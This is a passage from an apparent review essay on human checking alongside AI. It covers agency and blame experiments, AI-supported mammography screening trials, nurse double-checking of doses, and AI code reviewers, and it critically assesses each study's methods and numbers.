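Temporal binding is a less direct measure. When people press a key and something happens a moment later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than if they had only watched the same two events. Many psychologists take this as a sign that people feel they caused the effect. The measure is useful because people don't have to describe the feeling, so they can't easily adjust their answers to look good.

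However, people may judge the gap as shorter for other reasons. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, found that people judged the gap as no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones. They concluded that the effect comes from prediction and from combining information from different senses. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* used virtual reality to produce equally strong binding without intentional action.

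On the other side, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, defends binding as a reliable measure and found that it was stronger for more voluntary actions. But that evidence comes from experiments in which people read the time of an event off a rotating clock hand, and researchers often use other methods, especially online. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues compared two of these by having some people type an estimate of the gap and others reproduce it with key presses. The two often gave opposite patterns, depending on the length of the gap.

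### A virtual partner called Bobby

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used both ratings and binding in two online experiments. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points if they stopped it late, but lost the most if it turned red, which happened at an unpredictable size. They worked alone in some blocks of 24 rounds, while in others an artificial partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that acted in 30% of rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

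A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
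|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Control rating, second experiment | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Judged gap ÷ real gap, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Judged gap ÷ real gap, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Rounds in which the person acted, first experiment | 82% | – | 68% |
| Rounds in which the person acted, second experiment | 83% | 83% | 66% |

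People felt less in control when Bobby could act, but not when it only watched. Le and colleagues analysed only rounds in which the participant acted, so the fact that Bobby stopped the circle in some other rounds does not by itself explain the difference. They suggest that wondering what Bobby might do made it harder to decide when to act. The ratings are a rough measure, though, since people gave themselves an average of 32 for control over a circle they had only watched stop by itself.

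The judged gaps suggest the opposite, since a shorter gap is supposed to mean a stronger feeling of having caused the effect. Le and colleagues suggest that people felt this more strongly with Bobby because they had chosen to act when they could have left it to their partner. But the evidence for this difference is weak, and the fall in the control ratings is a much more reliable result. In the first experiment, the data were only about 2.3 times as likely if Bobby made a difference as if it made none, and combining both experiments raised this only to about 3. In the second experiment, the gaps did not differ significantly between Bobby being able to act and Bobby only watching, so it is unclear whether its ability to act mattered. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people press virtual buttons alone, with a computer or with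 another person, and found no overall difference in binding.

People may have acted less often because Bobby sometimes stopped the circle before they did and the scoring rewarded waiting, rather than because they were loafing. Finding out whether Bobby made the pair worse would require comparing how often the circle turned red.

Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, covered experiments that measured only how long people held down a key. Dolan reported that people's "unconscious brain activity" showed them tracking their own actions more closely, but the experiments did not measure brain activity. They also had no human partner for comparison, as the researchers told Dolan, so they can't show whether a machine affects people differently from a colleague.

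A doctoral thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, reports that people rated their control lower with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. According to Le and colleagues, Ciardo and colleagues found similar drops with a robot and a human partner, but none with a mechanical pump. It is hard to say which of these an office AI tool most resembles. Bobby's introduction encouraged people to see it as having intentions, and even feelings. Most companies would not introduce a reference checker that way.

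### Who gets the blame after an error

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. For some participants the team was a person and an AI system, and for others it was two people. An audit later found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't say which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

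| Study and mistake | Person judged | Share with AI teammate | Share with human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified client information | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
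| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. The effect was smallest in the first study, whose 302 participants still gave slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of the studies, but such consistent results are unlikely to be due to chance.

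They propose that people see an AI as lacking autonomy because it works within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In the second study, participants rated the human as having more freedom relative to an AI than relative to another employee. These ratings could account statistically for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame they had just given. A better test would vary how much authority the AI has.

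Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make people feel a greater threat to their self-worth. People thought that an AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

The slider may have contributed to the result. A participant who thought it makes no sense to hold software responsible could not assign the AI's share to its developer or the bank, only to the human. In the first study, answers varied more when the teammate was an AI, as we would expect if some participants thought this way and others readily blamed the AI.

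### Sharing credit and blame with a machine

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, avoided this problem by having people rate a driver and an AI assistant separately, on scales from −100 to 100. The 746 participants in the main study read about a drive that ended in a crash or a narrow escape, with the assistant either active or inactive. The assistant advised the driver either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the choice between these made no difference.

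When there was a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active, and the assistant 47 points more. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. People rated the assistant 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, even though most described it as a mere tool. This tendency may not be limited to machines. *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* notes that people also hold their group and other individuals more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

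In a follow-up, 194 people rated responsibility for a crash in a car whose warning system did not use AI. They did not rate the system as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with simpler tools. That seems right for the system's rating but less certain for the driver's, which still fell by 17 points. This fall was not significant in the main analysis, but the follow-up was much smaller than the main study and may have missed a real effect.

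People's judgments of responsibility also vary with how much the machine does. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 people one of three stories about a legal decision that turned out badly. The AI either searched documents for a human reviewer, recommended a decision that the reviewer could examine and revise, or did most of the analysis and left the reviewer to look for obvious procedural errors. Across the three stories, the reviewer's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The stories changed the AI's role and the reviewer's powers together, so we can't tell which mattered more. But people apparently don't put most of the blame on a human just for giving the final approval.

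### How far the findings conflict

Le and colleagues found that people felt less responsible working with Bobby than working alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that people felt more responsible working with the bank's AI than with a person. Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. Nyilasy and colleagues' studies did not include anyone working alone, but somebody who assesses loans alone has no teammate to share the blame and would presumably accept nearly all of it. In the three comparisons where participants judged themselves, they accepted 48% to 59% of the blame with an AI and 41% to 49% with a colleague. The AI teammate therefore probably reduced their sense of responsibility, but by less than a human teammate did, which would make the name "AI-Induced Human Responsibility" a little misleading.

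The driving results also fit this, since drivers had less responsibility with an active assistant than with an inactive one. The legal stories do too, since the reviewer's responsibility fell as the AI took over more of the work.

Control and blame may still differ. In the doctoral thesis, people felt less in control with either a human or a computer partner, whereas at the bank it mattered whether the teammate was a human or a computer. Perhaps people feel equally hampered by either partner while they work, but think afterwards that only a colleague can take blame. If so, a reviewer working with an AI could feel less in control and still get most of the blame, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

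The effect therefore depends on whether the AI replaces a person. If a firm gives a tool to a reader who used to work alone, the reader will probably feel less in control. If the tool replaces a second reader, the remaining reader will probably get, and accept, a larger share of the blame. None of these experiments tested what happens when a firm keeps both readers and adds the tool, as in the report example.

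None of these experiments measured how many errors people caught. The participants at the imaginary bank did not check any loans, and the gamblers could not have improved their odds by trying harder. Bobby's partners could see the circle growing, so they had nothing to search for. People did have to search in Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment, and those working after the robot missed more of the unmarked defects even though they felt responsible for the task.

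## Double checking and AI in medical and security screening

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on redundant checking outside the laboratory. In many countries, two people read every mammogram, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that both missed. Screening programmes have also tried AI in several roles, so researchers can examine whether people read less carefully when AI is used in some roles than in others.

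### How two radiologists read a mammogram

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, in which two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they are still suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, which is called arbitration. A reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

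If both radiologists think the images are normal, nobody looks again. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal result but before the next screening. Some interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening, but both radiologists missed others. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

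The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* counted what the second radiologist added in 99,013 screenings. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second radiologists, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. Their recalls produced about six and a half false alarms for each cancer, compared with just under four for the first radiologists. But the first radiologists knew a colleague would follow and might have found more than 616 cancers working alone, so the count doesn't show how much better two readers are than one.

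### Showing the second reader the first decision

Some English breast screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others show it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two practices using the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. At many centres, a recall that both readers support goes ahead without arbitration, so a second reader who simply follows the first removes a chance to correct a false alarm.

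When the first reader saw nothing wrong, second readers recalled 2.32% of women if they could see that decision and 2.33% if they could not. This comparison is more relevant to errors that both readers miss, because second readers who relied on a colleague's all-clear should have recalled fewer women. They seem to have followed their colleagues' alarms without becoming less careful when there was no alarm. However, even the blinded readers knew that a colleague had read the images, so the comparison can't detect a loss of effort in both groups.

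After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. They found 8.8 and 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lower recall rate may partly reflect differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. But six centres that used both practices showed a similar reduction in recalls, which makes an effect of blinding more likely.

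Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in a programme without arbitration, where blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs found 76%. The blinded pairs also sent more women without cancer for biopsies. These studies support blinding but differ on whether its main benefit is fewer false alarms or fewer missed cancers.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Before modern AI, many American radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Pesapane writes that hospitals adopted it widely, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. Pesapane partly blames the way radiologists read mammograms alongside the software.

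Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had found a possible reason in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Twenty readers judged 60 mammography cases with the detection software's marks, and 19 others judged them without. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled wrongly. Readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers it had failed to mark. Perhaps they took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

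*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with modern AI. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze paused slightly less often on these images with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

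A 6% fall in pauses seems too small to explain such a large loss. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as the people inspecting circuit boards after a robot may have dismissed defects. Or readers may have become more reluctant to recall anybody by the second session. When the AI wrongly marked a woman without cancer, they correctly cleared her 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. Wrong marks should not improve decisions, but a general reluctance to recall would explain both this improvement and the loss. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

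The AI also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, because the researchers had chosen cases to study its mistakes. The results therefore show how badly readers may do when the AI fails, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

In another eye-tracking experiment, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 exams, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Overall, they got better at telling women with cancer from women without it, and their reading time barely changed. Concentrating on fewer areas probably helps when the AI marks the right place but could hurt when the cancer is elsewhere, so the two experiments need not conflict.

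### AI that decides how many people look

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for the readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and required 44% fewer readings.

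Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, from 93 cancers to 82, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial did show that AI-supported screening was unlikely to raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set beforehand. With AI, screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

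These results are strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, which did at least as well as double reading with far less radiologist time. But the overall results could be good even if radiologists were less careful when reading areas the AI did not mark. For mammograms with a low risk score, the trial also changed two things at once, since it gave the reader an AI to rely on and removed the second reader.

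To investigate this, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her team are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. They will compare how radiologists in the two groups handled low-risk and high-risk images. The comparison could show that radiologists using the AI missed more of the cancers in low-risk images, despite the overall gain.

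### AI that labels mammograms normal

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, already provides some data of this kind. The AI labelled 57% of the exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also provided a safety net for the 1.5% it considered highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

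In a study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software. The AI group consisted of exams for which at least one of the two readers used it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar share of women.

The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. But if radiologists looked less carefully the first time because they expected an alert, they might have found some of the 204 cancers without the safety net.

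The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams labelled "normal", 30 seconds for exams with no label and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. The software could not record reading times in the control group, so we don't know how much of this difference the label caused. The exams labelled "normal" were probably easier to read, so faster reading alone is not evidence of complacency.

The AI also assessed the control group's exams, but only radiologists who used its software saw its predictions. Researchers can therefore compare how radiologists in each group handled the exams that the AI classified as normal.

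| Exams the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Women who had a biopsy, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these exams. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36, so the label may have led them to miss about 16. But they sent just as many of these exams to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more of the women, which suggests they had not stopped checking. The numbers are also small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

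The groups were not random either. Some radiologists could see the "normal" label in their worklist before they chose which software to use. They read those exams in the AI software and the rest in another program, partly because the other program let them enlarge all four images at once. If a radiologist noticed something suspicious in an exam labelled "normal" and switched programs to examine it, any cancer found would count towards the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for the radiologists' choices, but the figures in the table are unadjusted.

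If the "normal" label did cause 16 cancers to be missed, the safety net probably still led to the detection of several times as many, though in different women. The number of cancers that everyone missed after a "normal" label will remain unknown until researchers count the interval cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled "normal". Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, close to the actual gain of 17.6%, with 57% less reading. In the AI group, radiologists who read these exams found 20 cancers and raised almost 1,900 false alarms. A programme might reasonably stop reading such exams, or have radiologists read a few of them slowly, instead of having two people skim them all.

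### AI in place of one reader

AI can also serve as an independent reader of mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million screenings, found that the change in recalls under this arrangement ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. The change depended partly on how often the AI and the radiologist disagreed and how the programme settled their disagreements. When AI sorted the exams instead, recalls fell by an average of 11%.

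Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the arbitration step with past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. They combined the first radiologist's original decision with the AI's and asked 22 readers to arbitrate. Screening with AI as the second reader caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of human readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that it would save about 40% of reading time.

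Before arbitration, the AI or the first radiologist had flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers, while two radiologists had flagged 15%. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or whose cancer appeared later. They sometimes had good reason, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators missed those cancers because they did not believe a correct warning, which has little to do with how carefully they searched.

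The first radiologists in this study had made their decisions years earlier, with a human colleague as the other reader, so the results can't show whether radiologists read differently when their only partner is an AI.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review the mammograms of 220 women, along with marks from a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The four were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI, mainly because they removed more of its false alarms. Telling them who the first reader was raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

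Being more suspicious of the AI's marks did not seem to help the second readers find the cancers it had missed. The AI and the human first readers each caught about 84% of the cancers. After the second reading, the share rose to 90.7% when a human had read first, but only to 85.2% when the AI had. This difference is uncertain because the first readers missed few cancers. A reviewer who enjoys finding fault with an AI tool's comments may still fail to check the passages it didn't comment on.

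### AI after both readers have finished

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Scotland, in which radiologists made their decisions before seeing any AI results. The AI read 10,889 women's mammograms, but the radiologists saw its results only if it had flagged a woman they had decided not to recall. This happened 1,345 times. Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds. They led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that the radiologists had already found.

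Radiologists might relax because they know that an AI will check the same work after them. The laboratory experiments on automation did not test this. In GEMINI, ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. The higher rate gives no sign that readers relaxed, but it is weak evidence. De Vries and colleagues suggest that cancer may have been more common after pandemic delays, or that readers may have tried harder because they knew they were in a study.

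Four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration before the AI flagged them, so at least one reader had been suspicious. In these cases, the AI gave people a reason to reconsider a doubt they had dismissed.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated several ways for AI to replace some human readings. The best would have cut the number of readings by about a third while finding more cancers. But the simulations assume that radiologists would have made the same decisions with AI doing some of the readings. A much larger trial in England, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, may provide better evidence (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

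### Why people miss rare errors

A second checker may miss a larger share of errors than the first without being any less motivated. Suppose 10,000 items contain 100 errors and the first checker removes 90 of them. The second checker faces the other 10, about one in every thousand items instead of one in every hundred. If this checker would catch 80% of errors at the original rate but only 60% when they are this rare, they will find six of the ten instead of eight. Part of the gap between the first checker's 90% and the second's 60% therefore comes from the rarity of the errors, though a manager might attribute it to laziness. The remaining errors are probably also harder to see, since the first checker missed them.

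People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People searching for rare targets tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

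Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal work of an American hospital, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer.

AI sorting makes cancers rarer among the exams it considers normal, whereas in ordinary double reading both radiologists read every mammogram and so encounter cancers at the same rate. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,800 exams that the AI considered normal, and one in about 70 of the rest. English screening readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so a reader who saw only "normal" exams could go a year without finding a cancer. That reader would probably miss a larger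 share of the few cancers present, even if they felt fully responsible for every woman. Mixing these exams with others might help, but the software used in PRAIM offered a separate list of "normal" exams, which could make the problem worse.

Airports deal with the same problem by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, a form of seeded error. The fake weapons make threats seem more common, and Cymek explains that they are meant to help screeners notice real ones.

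Airports also use two people, but often give them different tasks. One screener looks at the X-ray image and flags suspicious bags for another to examine. If the second screener sees only flagged bags, they can clear a false alarm but can't catch a weapon that the first one missed. An office has the same gap if a manager reads only the passages that an AI tool or a colleague has questioned.

### When two nurses check a dose

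Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first gives it to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one for more than 93% of them. But only 36 checks, about 1% of those required, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose and asking for confirmation.

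Where the rules required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. The data are compatible with the odds of an error being anywhere from about a third lower to a fifth higher with a double check, so a useful benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence on whether independent checking works. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, so they use a lot of nursing time for an uncertain benefit.

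Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the rules did not require it, and errors were less common among these doses. Perhaps nurses take a check more seriously when they have asked for it because of a specific doubt. But the nurses who asked for optional checks may have been more careful in general, which would produce the same result.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review of 13 studies by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, found little evidence to settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

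Some hospital staff describe diffusion of responsibility. According to interview studies cited by Cymek, double checks can reduce each person's sense of responsibility, and people skip them under time pressure or defer to senior colleagues. These accounts make diffusion plausible, but it isn't needed to explain the weak results of Westbrook and colleagues, because a nurse who has just heard the wrong answer may repeat the mistake even while trying hard to get the dose right.

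### Separating diffusion from other causes

Field data can show that a second checker adds little, but they rarely show why. Cymek notes that studies comparing single and double reading of mammograms did not measure effort or report the first and second readers separately. The second reader's benefit might therefore have been small because of loafing or because both readers found the same cancers difficult. PRAIM measured reading times, but only for radiologists using AI.

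The English comparison of blinded and unblinded second readers comes closest to testing for diffusion of responsibility. But no comparison within a double-reading programme can show how having a colleague read the same cases affects a reader, because every reader in the programme has such a colleague.

A screening programme could test for diffusion of responsibility by telling radiologists that nobody else would read a randomly chosen batch of mammograms. The images, the time allowed and the number of cancers would have to be similar to those in their other batches. If radiologists found a larger share of the cancers when they thought they were the only reader, the rarity of cancer and their workload could not explain the difference. To protect the women, a second radiologist could still read the batch afterwards. A separate test could hide the AI's "normal" label on a random sample of exams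 and compare how many cancers radiologists found with and without it.

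## What happened to code review when AI reviewers joined

Screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers their readers missed, but none of the large studies of AI code review described here measures how many faults reviewers overlooked. Software projects do record who reviewed each change, how long it took and what they wrote, so researchers can still see how people's behaviour changed when projects added AI reviewers.

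### Where the AI reviewer comes in

A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which shows the proposed lines beside the old ones. The programmer or a tool chooses reviewers, who comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. A satisfied reviewer approves the change. A maintainer, who looks after the project, then merges it into the program. The reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person.

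An AI reviewer usually adds a step before or alongside the human review. Copilot Reviewer, which the code-hosting site GitHub introduced in February 2025, summarises a change, points out possible bugs and suggests revisions, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge it. People who review after it can normally see its comments, so the process is unblinded sequential checking. The change itself may also come from an AI agent, which carries out a programming task in several steps with little supervision.

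Sometimes only the AI leaves a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories, which each hold a project's code and its history. Among pull requests with at least one review, the reviewers were as follows.

| Reviewers | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI and humans | 34.3% | 21.9% |
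| Humans only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

Humans took part in 42% of the reviews of AI-written changes, slightly less than the 47% for human-written ones, but their comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Some changes in the "AI only" group probably had a human reader too, since maintainers can read a change without commenting.

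*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45.2% of code changes that only an AI reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only humans reviewed. Poor feedback may be one reason, because for 12 of the 13 AI reviewers studied, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average. Maintainers may also ignore changes they don't want, leaving the AI as the only reviewer of changes that were never going to be accepted. A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop some changes.

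### Faster decisions and an odd measure of quality

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. They compared reviews from before the projects had AI reviewers with reviews from two later periods, when projects first used language models that only commented on the code, then AI agents that could also look up the rest of the project and run tools. They measured speed as the number of days until a decision per 1,000 lines changed.

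| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change once agents joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Heavy use of language models from early on | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Little use until agents, then heavy use | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

In the projects that sped up, decisions came fastest when an agent opened the review or several agents took part. In most of these reviews, the agent posted a summary of the change and a human replied with one short comment. In one case, the human admitted they couldn't reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it.

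That could be a human leaving the work to the machine, but agents were also more likely to open the reviews of routine maintenance, which may need only a short reply. Zhong and colleagues still found faster decisions after adjusting for the type and size of each change, though they could not adjust for how difficult it was to check. Dividing decision time by size might also make reviews with agents look faster, because agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes in these projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because decisions that took more than two days also became less likely.

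No way of combining humans and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality. However, Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the review process. There were six of these:

- a decision that took more than two days
- a change of more than 500 lines
- more than three rounds of requested revisions
- a missing description or missing context
- a reviewer who handled at least half of the author's pull requests
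- no reviewer other than the author

After AI reviewers joined, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI.

Most of this gap came from authors having the same reviewer repeatedly, a pattern that appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of reviews involving agents. Among people, this pattern is a sensible warning sign, since two colleagues who always review each other may come to share blind spots. But a project that runs one AI tool on every change will automatically show the pattern, even if just as many different people review each author's work as before.

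The last warning sign has the opposite flaw. A review by an AI alone counts as a review, so a project could replace all its human reviewers with one tool and never trigger the warning. The study therefore gives good evidence that decisions got faster in many projects, but hardly any about whether more faults got past review.

### More changes to review

If an AI reviewer saves maintainers time, they might spend that time reading the remaining code more closely, or they might just receive more code. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the arrival of Copilot Reviewer as a natural experiment. They compared 689 maintainers before and after the tool first appeared in their reviews, using maintainers who had not yet used it as a control group.

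After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. This suggests they didn't simply leave the reading to Copilot, although some of the extra comments may have been replies to it. Human contributors sent a burst of pull requests in the first month and later sent fewer than those in the control group, while automated accounts kept sending more. Most of these accounts were simple bots that follow fixed rules, so AI agents didn't account for most of the increase.

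Copilot's effect on merge speed depended on whether a human or a bot wrote the change. At any given moment, a human-written pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than one it had not reviewed, while a bot-written one was about 21% less likely. Human-written changes also got smaller after adoption, and small changes merge faster, but size doesn't seem to explain the gain. Among changes of average size, those with a Copilot review still merged faster.

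This was only partly a natural experiment. GitHub chose the launch date, but each project chose whether and when to use the tool. Some maintainers may have switched it on because they expected more work, in which case the extra work partly caused the adoption. Either way, maintainers with an AI reviewer tended to have more to review, so if they paid less attention to each change, overload is as plausible a cause as trust in the AI.

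### Do reviewers become easier to please?

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs that people stop scrutinising AI-written code as they get used to it. They followed 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

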